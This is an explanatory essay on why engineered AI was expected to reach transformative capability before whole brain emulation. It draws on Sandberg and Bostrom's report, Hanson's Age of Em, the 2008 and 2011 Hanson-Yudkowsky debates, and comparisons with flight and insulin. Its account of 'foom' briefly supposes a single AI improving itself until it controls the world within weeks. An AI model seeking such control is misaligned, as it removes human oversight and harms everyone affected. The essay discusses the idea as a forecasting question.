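# Why engineered AI was expected to arrive before brain emulation, and how emulation's proponents replied

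## The two routes and what it means for one to come first

There are two main ways to build a machine that can do what human minds do. One is engineered AI, also called de novo AI, in which engineers design a system, or train one on data, without copying any particular brain. All of today's machine-learning systems are of this kind. The other is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan one human brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run the model. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), sets the standard that the copy should behave essentially as the original brain would. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls such a copy an em and describes an economy in which ems do almost all the work.

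Emulation requires surprisingly little understanding of the brain. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares it to moving a program that runs only on an old computer onto a new one. One way is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Another is to write an emulator, software that makes the new computer look like the old one to the program, and then move the program over without working out what is in it. Engineered AI resembles the rewrite. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes emulation as copying biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it, though Sandberg and Bostrom grant that researchers would still need enough theory to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

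### What emulation needs

Emulation needs scanning, cell models and compute.

Scanning a brain means recording which cells it contains, how they connect and, as far as possible, which molecules sit at the connections. The map of connections alone is called the connectome. Technicians currently scan a dead brain by preserving it with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometers thick and imaging each slice. So far they have covered about one cubic millimeter of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole.

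A cell model is a set of rules for how a given kind of neuron or synapse (the junction between two neurons) takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Emulation needs these rules as well as a scan, because even a very detailed scan records the brain only at a single moment.

Compute is the processing power and memory that the finished model uses, and it depends heavily on how much biology the model must include. At the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, most participants guessed that the detail needed was somewhere between a network of individually firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of each cell.

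The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently and treats the recording of living brains as a separate part, because wiring does not reveal how strongly or how fast a cell responds. Modelers need measurements of activity to set those values and to check the result.

### Simulation, emulation and kinds of copy

Both reports distinguish emulation from simulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ for an input $I$, and produces an output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabeling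 of the states.

Read strictly, this requirement is too demanding for a brain emulation. Brains are very probably chaotic, so any small initial error would grow until the copy diverged from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are also noisy and still work. If a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, the model behaves in a way the original might have.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same distinction applies to models trained on brain data. According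 to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford scientists want to train a brain model on data that they will collect over five years. Such a model could predict recordings accurately and still be a simulation, if the training constrains its outputs but not its inner workings.

Emulations can also differ in whom they copy. A generic human emulation would show the full range of behavior and learning typical of the species, without copying any particular person. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. A copy of an experienced accountant would already be trained, while a generic emulation would have to learn the job. A partial emulation is less complete than either and models only one region, or the whole brain roughly.

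A frozen emulation, one whose synapses never change, could react and draw on old memories, but it could not learn or form new ones. It does not qualify as an emulation on the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, because they require at least full plasticity (the changes in synapses through which brains learn), including the growth and loss of connections. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise require even the generic copy to have a full capacity to learn. The scan alone cannot supply that capacity. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes the connectome as a static resource that researchers have to combine with other information to study learning.

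Something close to a frozen emulation of a fly already exists. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes a brain model that steers a simulated body with 87 joints. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, taken from a map of a real fruit fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events to the brain model and a few of the model's output signals back to the body. The fly heads for food it can taste, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. It is also only a partial copy, because the team chose by hand how brain signals translate into movement, and separate software that imitates real flies produces the walking.

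A frozen human copy might be worth a little. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most em work, each made for one task and ended after it, and these already give up the chance to learn from the job. But a worker who could not remember the start of a meeting would be of limited help by the end of it.

### Brain-inspired AI

A third route, called neuromorphic or brain-inspired AI, lies between the two. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes it as studying the brain, copying certain key features of its design, and building an intelligence with some similarities to ours. According to Eth, this requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less detailed knowledge. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an AI built with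 only a few insights from brains could be very unlike a person.

The border between engineered AI and emulation is not sharp, and Eth places a generic human emulation somewhere between brain-inspired AI and the copy of an individual. In deciding which route came first, though, brain-inspired AI counts as engineered because it copies no particular brain. If brain research led to brain-inspired AI before anyone had a working emulation, engineered AI would have come first partly because of progress toward emulation.

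### Three senses of "first"

The race is to transformative capability, a term that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Three years later Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it, so Karnofsky's more detailed version is useful. An AI qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

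- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, as a surveillance or weapons technology might be.

Karnofsky stresses that a system could qualify by outperforming humans in a fairly small number of areas. Engineered AI therefore has more ways to qualify than a faithful brain emulation does, because an emulation that works at all has all of a person's abilities.

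"First" can mean first to exist in a laboratory, first to cost less than a human wage for the same work, or first to change the world. Suppose a research group runs a faithful human emulation on a supercomputer at a thousandth of real speed, which Hanson would call a milli-em, before any engineered system can match a person. Emulation has then come first in the laboratory sense. But this em needs 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to do one hour's work. If the supercomputer costs $1,000 an hour to run (an invented figure), that hour of work costs a million dollars, far more than a human wage.

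Running the em faster or slower would not make its work much cheaper, because Hanson expects the cost of the hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range. To match a human wage of $50 an hour, the price of the em's work would have to fall 20,000-fold, or a little over fourteen halvings. If the cost of compute halved every two years, that would take nearly thirty years, and in that time engineered AI could become able to do the same jobs for less than either the em or the human.

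An em becoming cheaper than a person would not immediately transform the economy. Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware only after something like a thousand people have become ems and compete for jobs. Eth points out that this transition requires the cost of ems to drop below that of human labor for most jobs, and the economy to more or less settle into its new shape, before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI, which ems themselves would be working on.

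The length of the gap depends on which requirement is met last. If it is compute, the first ems are slow and expensive, as in the example. If it is scanning, and compute has become cheap in the meantime, the first em might undercut human wages almost at once, and the three senses of "first" would nearly coincide. Bostrom makes the related point that the order in which the requirements are met determines how much warning the world gets.

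### The claim

The claim is that engineered AI reaches transformative capability before emulation does if no one makes a special effort to change the order. It uses the third sense of "first", but counts a technology as arriving once it is good and cheap enough to change the world on that scale, which may be well before the change is complete. A laboratory em running at a thousandth of real speed would therefore not refute the claim. Neither would a world in which governments banned large AI training runs and spent the money on brain scanning, because the claim assumes no such effort.

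Informed people have denied that engineered AI would arrive before brain emulation. *The Age of Em* rests on the expectation that, when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability.

Someone can think brain emulation is possible, even likely this century, and still expect engineered AI to come first. Some critics go further and argue that emulation is infeasible. According to the guide to Bostrom's book, the physicist Richard Jones holds this view because he thinks a model would have to go down to the level of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation depends on there being some level of detail below which the finer workings stop mattering to the larger ones, as the currents inside a computer chip stop mattering once one knows the bits. If brains have no such level, emulation fails, and engineered AI comes first if it comes at all.

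The claim is also separate from the question of which order would be better. Eth would prefer emulation to come first. Emulations of able and ethical people could think faster than biological humans, and Eth would rather have them build the more powerful engineered AI than have us build it. Eth also concedes that a push for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI instead, which both Eth and Bostrom consider the least safe of the three. One can agree with all of this and still expect engineered AI to arrive first, and people who want emulation first have the most reason to ask whether that is the likely order.

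As of late 2026, engineered AI is far ahead. Its systems do skilled work every day, while whole-brain models have reproduced recognizable behavior only for small animals such as worms and flies. Emulation also receives much less effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Most forecasts now concentrate on deep learning, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats emulation as an alternative pathway.

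Engineered AI's lead over emulation does not show that the lead was predictable, or for what reasons. There are four arguments for expecting it. The first, which rests on the oldest idea, is that people built aircraft without copying birds, so they will probably build thinking machines without copying brains. The second is that emulation needs scanning, cell models and compute all at once, so it cannot arrive until the slowest of them is ready. The commercial argument is that machine learning attracts money because it yields something to sell at every step, whereas emulation pays mostly at the end. The spin-off argument is that the brain research emulation depends on will give AI developers useful principles before anyone has a complete copy of a brain.

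## What Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected, and why

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, many of the comments and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. They argued mostly about speed. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it went from obscurity to controlling the world in weeks, or perhaps a couple of years. They called this "foom", and Hanson thought it very unlikely. Along the way they also discussed whether engineered AI or brain emulation would arrive first.

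On 18 November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. They also seemed to agree that it could be reached either by emulating real human brains or by what Hanson called direct hand-coding, which would rest on a few big insights and many little ones. They disagreed only "modestly" about which would succeed first, with Hanson thinking emulation more likely and Yudkowsky engineered AI. They disagreed much more about foom, which Hanson gave a chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky gave a chance above 10%.

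Foom affects the expected order of arrival because, if an AI can go from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks, today's unimpressive AI is little evidence of how far off engineered AI is. Hanson expected gradual progress, so he judged the remaining distance from the pace so far.

### Hanson's two dates

Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, and gave his reasons in a few lines. He took at face value both the visible progress of hand-coded AI and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away. Reasonable projections of trends suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades, or until some time between 2028 and 2068, counting from 2008.

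Hanson had been using emulation as a yardstick for a while. In *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, a mailing list message, Hanson (2007) defended starting from a rough date for emulation and then asking whether AI would come sooner or later. He also complained that people who are asked for a date tend to respond as if to a survey of attitudes, and said he wanted concrete arguments instead. The yardstick is appealing because anyone can extrapolate from the long record of computing prices, while nobody has a comparable record of progress in understanding intelligence.

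The comparison is loose, though, because "many decades" has no exact length, and most people would call five decades many. Someone who expected engineered AI in 2055 and emulation in 2060 could accept both of Hanson's premises and still reject his conclusion.

The trends also cover only part of what emulation requires, because compute has a trend line and scanning has something like one, but cell modeling does not. Hanson more or less conceded this in 2011, when an audience member asked how fast the first emulation would run. He said that modeling brain cells might be the last piece to arrive, and that its timing was harder to predict than that of scanning. Hardware trends are therefore a better guide to when the hardware will be sufficient for emulation than to when emulation will work.

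The dates rested on a view about what minds are made of, which probably mattered more than the dates themselves. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many small, separable things it contains, such as facts, routines, strategies and habits of attention. He thought content mattered most. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of thousands of small things that people have got right there over a long time. A better-planned city built in the desert would not attract many residents.

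On this view, an engineered machine has to acquire a vast stock of content almost from scratch, while an emulation gets all of it from the scan. In 2011 Hanson called emulation the most likely way for the content of human heads to end up in silicon. In a December 2008 post, he had imagined people switching to machine hardware within the next century by becoming ems, and only later making AIs by moving the contents of those minds into new architectures.

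Hanson's example of how to get content without emulation was Cyc, a project in which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a self-modifying program that improved for a time and then stalled. He concluded that it had stalled because it knew too little. Cyc was supposed to accumulate enough knowledge to read and learn without help. Hanson found the theory plausible and admired the result, but he noted that Cyc had covered only a small fraction of common sense and took this as a reason not to expect human-level AI soon.

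Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with arbitrary symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic. Hanson replied that people would also lose the ability to converse if someone scrambled every word they heard. Neither man expected Cyc to reach human-level ability soon. Hanson took its slow progress as evidence about AI in general, while Yudkowsky took it as evidence only about a bad method.

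This may explain why they interpreted the same fifty years of AI research so differently. Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone in the field had been trying to build intelligence without understanding it, whether by programming in facts, imitating neurons or waiting for it to emerge from sheer size. If so, progress was slow because those approaches were poor, and its pace does not show how hard the problem is. He also distrusted the older researchers on whom Hanson relied. In 2011 he said that the most senior people in AI were often those who had spent the longest time failing to build it, though he had met smart exceptions.

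These are fair reasons to discount Hanson's evidence, but they are not evidence that the right approach would be quick. Anyone with an untried approach could give the same reasons.

### Yudkowsky's view from causes

Yudkowsky had once made forecasts like Hanson's, extrapolating computing prices to estimate when a computer would match a brain's processing power. He stopped when he decided that the date meant little unless one was copying the brain's own algorithms. A machine with a different design would need a different amount of hardware, depending on how good the design was. He expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human while using fewer operations and less data.

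Emulation has to wait for enough compute to run a brain. If Yudkowsky was right about efficiency, engineered AI does not, so it could arrive first, and the trends used to predict when emulation will arrive are little help in predicting when engineered AI will.

In "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November 2008, Yudkowsky explained when he thought trends were worth trusting. An engineer can calculate a moon rocket's path before launch because each part of the problem is precisely predictable. People planning projects are usually too optimistic, so when a project resembles many earlier ones, it is wiser to assume it will go about as those did than to reason through its details. But past cases stop being a guide when the underlying causes change, as he thought they would with machine intelligence. The best anyone can do then is to work through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions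 where the evidence strongly favors one side.

The drawback of Yudkowsky's method is that it produces no dates. He wrote that even a perfect understanding of intelligence might not let him predict how long an AI would take to solve a given problem. He could still have a view on whether engineered AI or emulation would come first, because that requires only a comparison. He thought understanding usually comes before successful imitation, and he supported this mostly with the history of inventions such as aircraft.

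Hanson based many of his expectations on the historical series of jumps in economic growth, but he did not treat trends as laws. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson gave this a chance of between a quarter and a half. He defended his method in a 2013 post, saying he preferred concepts that a large community had already tested on related problems to concepts that one person had recently made up. For growth in broad capabilities, that community was economists. Yudkowsky objected that all of economists' experience came from a world in which human brains did the thinking.

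Yudkowsky explained most clearly in the 2011 debate why he did not share the older researchers' pessimism. He distinguished hard problems from confusing ones. People know that building a star is hard because it requires gathering an enormous quantity of hydrogen in one place. Nobody knows the steps for building a mind, so people who try to think of a plan come up with nothing, and this feels like difficulty. But according to Yudkowsky, nobody knows that the problem is difficult "apart from being confusing". In 2008 he had made a similar point about alchemists, who memorized long lists of reactions and found their work very hard. Much of that work became easier once chemists understood atoms and molecules.

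If nobody knows how hard the problem will be once the confusion lifts, it might be easy or as hard as building a star. This argument weakens Hanson's premise, since the researchers who said "many decades" may have been reporting their confusion. But it gives no reason to expect engineered AI within the two to six decades that Hanson allowed for emulation. To give one, Yudkowsky needed some idea of how much was left to understand.

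### How many insights, and how often

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that engineered AI would need new general principles. Whether it would arrive before brain emulation then depended, to a first approximation, on how many of these principles were missing and how often people find them.

Hanson raised this on 7 December 2008, in a comment on a post in which Yudkowsky criticized attempts to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky counted copying the brain neuron by neuron among these attempts, though he granted that it would eventually work. Hanson wrote that some systems are just a mass of details that one has to master. He added that anyone relying on insight has to ask how often such insights occur and how many would be needed, and that the record so far was not especially encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people are likely to find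 them in a reasonable time are very different questions, which should be considered separately and in order.

He was right that they are different. A short and elegant theory of intelligence could exist and go undiscovered for three hundred years, so establishing that it exists does not settle which route comes first. That depends on how soon people would find the theory, and Yudkowsky offered little on that question in 2008.

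Hanson pressed the point in his own post the same day. Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would together multiply its power by $2^{20}$, or about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. So he asked what evidence there was for a "dense sequence" of powerful insights into architecture. In his reading of AI research, he had seen the same few concepts rearranged over and over.

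This was a question about foom, which requires much more than engineered AI coming first. For foom, each insight has to give a single project enough of a boost to find the next one before anyone else catches up. For engineered AI to come first, the insights only have to arrive before emulation does. Ten unconnected groups could each find one over thirty years and publish it, without any runaway, and engineered AI would still come first if emulation took forty. Hanson could therefore be right that there is no dense sequence of insights and still be wrong about the order.

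Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he had been asking himself how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He then argued that evolution is a poor designer, that it put the human brain together haphazardly, and that neurons are extremely slow next to transistors. Hanson took this as Yudkowsky's answer and replied that although better designs may well exist, this does not show how easy they are to find or how much of a mind's ability comes from its design. Yudkowsky said the passage had not been about that question.

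Yudkowsky did give a number in June 2011, when he debated Hanson at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. He used an encyclopedia of cognitive science to compare what people already seemed to understand with what they did not. He then asked how many more insights as big as the one into causality in Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* would fill the gap. His answer was about ten, definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. He described this as one of his more intuitive judgments, which he could not back with a large body of experiments.

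Suppose AI needs ten insights, which arrive one after another, and nothing else holds it back. Hanson expected emulation in twenty to sixty years. The ten insights would be complete within twenty years if one arrived every two years, and within sixty if one arrived every six. If AI needed a hundred insights, one would have to arrive about every seven months to finish within even sixty years. The estimate of ten therefore doesn't settle whether AI or emulation would come first without a rate of insights, and neither man gave one. Hanson thought the rate was low, and Yudkowsky thought it depended on finding bright researchers and leaving them alone.

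Yudkowsky had two further reasons to think the number was small. One was the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He thought at least 90% of that was junk. The genome's roughly 30,000 genes also have to specify the whole body, so the instructions for a brain must take up less space than a large computer program.

The genome's size limits the amount of information in the design, but it is weaker evidence of how many ideas the design contains. A reader commenting on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than an enormous file of parts descriptions containing only ten. Other readers pointed out that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so the genome is not the complete set of instructions.

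Yudkowsky's other reason was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas, and about five million years is too short a time for evolution to have added much complex machinery. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in architecture can make an enormous difference in ability. Hanson replied that humans gained the ability to pass on what they learned through language, and that the culture they accumulated explains the rest of the difference. He saw this as another case of content mattering more than design.

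The chimpanzee argument is weaker support than it looks for Yudkowsky's view that engineered AI would arrive before emulation, regardless of whether he or Hanson is right about culture. It concerns only the last step, from something like a chimpanzee to something like a person. An engineer who starts with a computer also has to get as far as the chimpanzee, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years. That earlier stage might require many insights even if the last step takes only a few powerful ones.

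Hanson expected few powerful insights partly because of economic studies of innovation. These found that most of innovation's value comes from many small improvements, and that ideas with wide application are rare and usually need many small supporting ones. He thought this should apply especially to intelligence, which covers nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was less like a city and more like a car, which has a particular design and does a particular job.

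Hanson also drew on the recent history of AI, writing in 2011 that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, or when a team combined many small contributions. His example of the second was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February.

This observation is in tension with his forecast. If AI advances mainly because hardware gets cheaper, then engineered AI benefits from falling prices just as emulation does, and a shortage of insights need not hold it back. Its slow progress up to 2008 would then partly reflect expensive computers, and would be a poor guide to its pace once they were cheap. A shortage of content might not hold it back either. In December 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence, but if he was wrong, machines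 could acquire content without a brain scan or people typing it in.

Yudkowsky expected AI to learn from raw data, including text from the internet, but he expected its design to come from deep understanding. When asked in an earlier conversation whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not". Neither man gave much weight to the possibility that modest insights, large amounts of data and a lot of compute might be enough, which is closer to how engineered AI advanced.

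### The vote at Jane Street

The Jane Street debate ended with a vote on only part of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The motion was that those who move first in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against; afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson 7, so Hanson won in the sense that the balance moved his way. He made little of it because he thought that people with contrarian positions usually win such debates. The moderator attributed the missing votes to more people being undecided. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion of the event, one reader doubted that anyone could name a winner, since the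 margin had moved by only 6 votes while 20 voters had dropped out.

The motion was not about which route would come first, so a listener who expected engineered AI to beat emulation by decades could still vote against it, on the grounds that many companies would advance together. A listener who expected emulation first could also vote in favor. Hanson admitted during the debate that an emulation might give one group a sudden advantage if computing was already cheap enough for the group to make a great many copies at once. He thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive when the other requirements for emulation were ready.

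### From many decades to centuries

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson replaced "many decades" with a calculated figure of two to four centuries. He had been asking AI researchers with about twenty years' experience in a branch of the field what share of the distance to human-level ability their branch had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, and most had not noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

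This question is better than asking for a date because researchers answer it from work they have seen first hand, which partly addresses his 2007 complaint that attitudes were passing for estimates. The result fits the book's assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, since at the pace the researchers described, a century would cover only a quarter to a half of the distance.

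The estimate still has weaknesses, starting with its small, informal sample. The researchers had to judge how much of the distance had been covered without knowing the full distance. Yudkowsky's point about confusion applies here, because a person who does not know what steps remain cannot say what share of the work is done. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but a new method can speed up most branches of the field at once, even after twenty years of steady progress in each. Deep learning had already begun to do that by 2016.

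Scientific American reported that the book was winning admiring reviews even from people who found its extrapolations improbable. Open Philanthropy later funded Hanson to study how things might go if advanced AI resembled ordinary software rather than being based on emulation.

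## The comparison with flight

Yudkowsky's main historical support for his view that understanding comes before successful imitation was the airplane. The comparison is much older than his debate with Hanson. For centuries, people who wanted to fly strapped on artificial wings and flapped. The first successful airplane had rigid wings and propellers. Turned into an argument about the order in which engineered AI and emulation will arrive, the comparison runs as follows:

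1. A natural ability can rest on a principle much simpler than the organism that has the ability.
2. Finding that principle and building a machine on it takes less time than copying the organism.
3. Intelligence resembles flight in both respects.
4. So engineered AI will arrive before brain emulation.

The principle behind flight is lift. A wing that moves through the air at a slight upward tilt pushes air down, and the air pushes the wing up. A bird produces lift with feathers, muscle and flapping, but a rigid wing driven by a propeller also produces it, so an airplane designer does not need to know how feathers grow.

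The argument depends on how long a design takes to work out, which is easy to confuse with how hard it is to build. A bicycle is easier to make than a cathedral, yet people built cathedrals for centuries before anyone thought of a bicycle. An engineered mind could likewise be much simpler than a copied brain and still come later, because nobody knew what to build.

### From the Turing test to whole-bird emulation

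AI researchers first used the comparison for a different purpose, to criticize the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation, and critics complained that this made resemblance to humans the goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig joke in their standard AI textbook that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test in the 1990s, and Ford (2019) still thought the test had misdirected AI, much as an interest in feathers and flapping misdirected early attempts at flight. Ford writes that the Wright brothers instead asked about lift, stability and how a craft turns in the air. He expects the laws of thought to apply to any reasoner, as the laws of aerodynamics apply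 to any wing.

This is advice about what to aim for, and it doesn't settle whether engineered AI or brain emulation would arrive first. Someone could agree that AI need not resemble a person and still expect that finding the laws of thought will take longer than scanning a brain.

Yudkowsky used flight to argue that it is hard to build AI without understanding intelligence. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post of 7 December 2008 included in his and Hanson's collection, he recounted talking with a man who thought intelligence was too difficult to understand and wanted to build AI without understanding it. The man suggested neural networks, and then a neuron-by-neuron duplicate of a brain. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. He said you need the concept of lift to see how something could fly without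 being just like a bird. The man replied that this was too hard, and that people had to copy something they knew worked.

Yudkowsky conceded that copying a brain would eventually work, so his remark about lift can support only a claim about speed, even though his answer makes understanding sound necessary. He also conceded that re-running evolution would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. Apart from speed, he objected that people who did not know how their AI worked could not predict that it would do any good.

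Yudkowsky mentions birds in two other passages, though neither is mainly about which route comes first. In November 2008 Hanson described a world in which companies sell ems. He expected developers to reduce the computation an em needs by several factors of ten through trying shortcuts and checking that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky commented that claiming developers could make a "whole-bird emulation" hugely more efficient without understanding it went much further than proposing one. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

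Hanson's answer is reasonable but incomplete. A developer can delete a detail, run the model, and see whether it still behaves normally, and so learn which details matter without learning why. But Yudkowsky's comment has some bearing on whether emulation or engineered AI would arrive first. An em has to be cheap before it can transform an economy, and if cutting the last few factors of ten in cost required real understanding of the brain, emulation would lose part of its main advantage.

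The other passage comes from a 2008 chapter on global risk. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a Boeing 747 from scratch than to enlarge a bird or graft jet engines onto one. He was answering people who hoped that the first superhuman intelligences would be scanned humans, upgraded step by step until they were far cleverer than anyone alive. The giant bird stands for the upgraded person. An ordinary em corresponds to an ordinary bird, and Hanson's em economy does not need upgraded ems. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before any sane upgrade of a scanned person, but his reason there was that scanning would require more computing power and probably better brain science than AI does.

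### How people learned to fly

The Wrights flew a powered airplane in December 1903. Human-powered flapping flight came in August 2010, when a University of Toronto aircraft called the Snowbird stayed up for about 20 seconds after a car towed it into the air. This delay of more than a century looks like strong support for the argument.

Much of that delay comes from the weakness of human muscles, though. The first well-documented takeoff of a fixed-wing aircraft under its pilot's own power was in 1961, so the gap between fixed and flapping wings is about fifty years when both aircraft are human-powered. Even those fifty years partly reflect a lack of interest, because few people had a reason to spend money on flapping once airplanes worked. On the other hand, the Snowbird copied only the flapping. Copying a whole bird would be far harder, and nobody has come close to doing it.

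In a tongue-in-cheek post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers how hard it would be to copy a bird faithfully. Birds find their way by the sun and stars, low-frequency sounds, distant smells and the Earth's magnetic field. They seem to detect this field in the retina, by a process that probably involves quantum mechanics. A faithful copy would have to reproduce all of these abilities, none of which an airplane needs.

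People who copy a system they do not understand cannot tell in advance which details they can leave out. But an incomplete copy can still be useful. A copied bird that flew well but got lost would still be a flying machine, and a brain emulation with no sense of smell could still do accounts. How hard it is to copy something depends on how much of the original is needed, and flight requires so little of a bird that copying one was never sensible.

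The Wrights also took more from birds than Ford's contrast suggests. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings, and later fought rivals in court over the method. Orville afterwards played down what they had learned from birds, comparing it to learning a trick from a magician, where you notice how it is done only after you know what to look for.

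An online essay, *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, uses the same history to defend the view that AI is like a brain. The Wright brothers spent a long time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, refined the models in a wind tunnel and built new gliders from the results. The essay therefore treats an airplane as a bird-like machine, even though its wings have no feathers and do not fold or flap. If that is right, the airplane corresponds to brain-inspired AI. Brain-inspired AI counts as engineered, so engineered AI would still be expected before emulation, but flight would be a poor example of engineers succeeding by ignoring nature.

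By about 1800, the English engineer George Cayley had worked out that a fixed wing could supply lift while something else supplied thrust. Building an airplane still took another century, because it also required adequate control and a light enough engine.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an argument between forecasters. One, called Shorty, predicts the date of flight from the date when engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Shorty's opponent objects that people may have to find a design by trial and error, as evolution did, through generations of crashed machines. Kokotajlo plots the data on engines and concludes that Shorty's method would have worked.

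If AI is like that, engineered AI has to wait for hardware just as emulation does, and it comes first only if it needs less hardware or can use hardware that arrives earlier. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less computation than a brain, but he had to argue for that separately. It doesn't follow from the history of flight, because Shorty's rule is that the machine becomes possible at about the point where the engine matches the muscle.

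### Whether flight is a typical case

Tim Tyler argues in *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that flight is one of many cases in which engineers did not copy nature in detail. They did not develop water filters by scanning kidneys, or design the Hoover Dam by scanning beaver dams. Solar panels bear little resemblance to leaves, or submarines to fish. Engineers learned from nature that these things were possible and took some inspiration from it, but worked out the details themselves. Tyler accepts looking to the brain for clues, but objects to the idea that a scanned person will be running on a computer before any other kind of intelligent machine works. He thinks hardly anyone will want emulation by the time it is feasible, just as hardly anyone wants airplanes that flap their wings.

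Medicine has counterexamples, in which people used something from nature before they understood how it worked. Doctors began treating patients with penicillin, which is made by a mold, in the early 1940s, but biochemists did not work out how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls until the 1950s and 1960s.

Insulin is a closer parallel to emulation. By the mid-1950s the biochemist Frederick Sanger had worked out the sequence of insulin's 51 amino acids, the chemical units from which cells build proteins. In 1978 scientists put DNA coding for human insulin into bacteria, which then made it. Nobody at the time could have designed a new protein to do the same job. Copying worked decades before anyone designed useful proteins from scratch.

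It won partly because insulin is tiny, and partly because bacteria already contain the machinery that reads DNA and builds what it specifies. In emulation terms, the bacteria served as the emulator, and the scientists only had to supply the program. Brain researchers have to write the emulator themselves, in the form of cell models.

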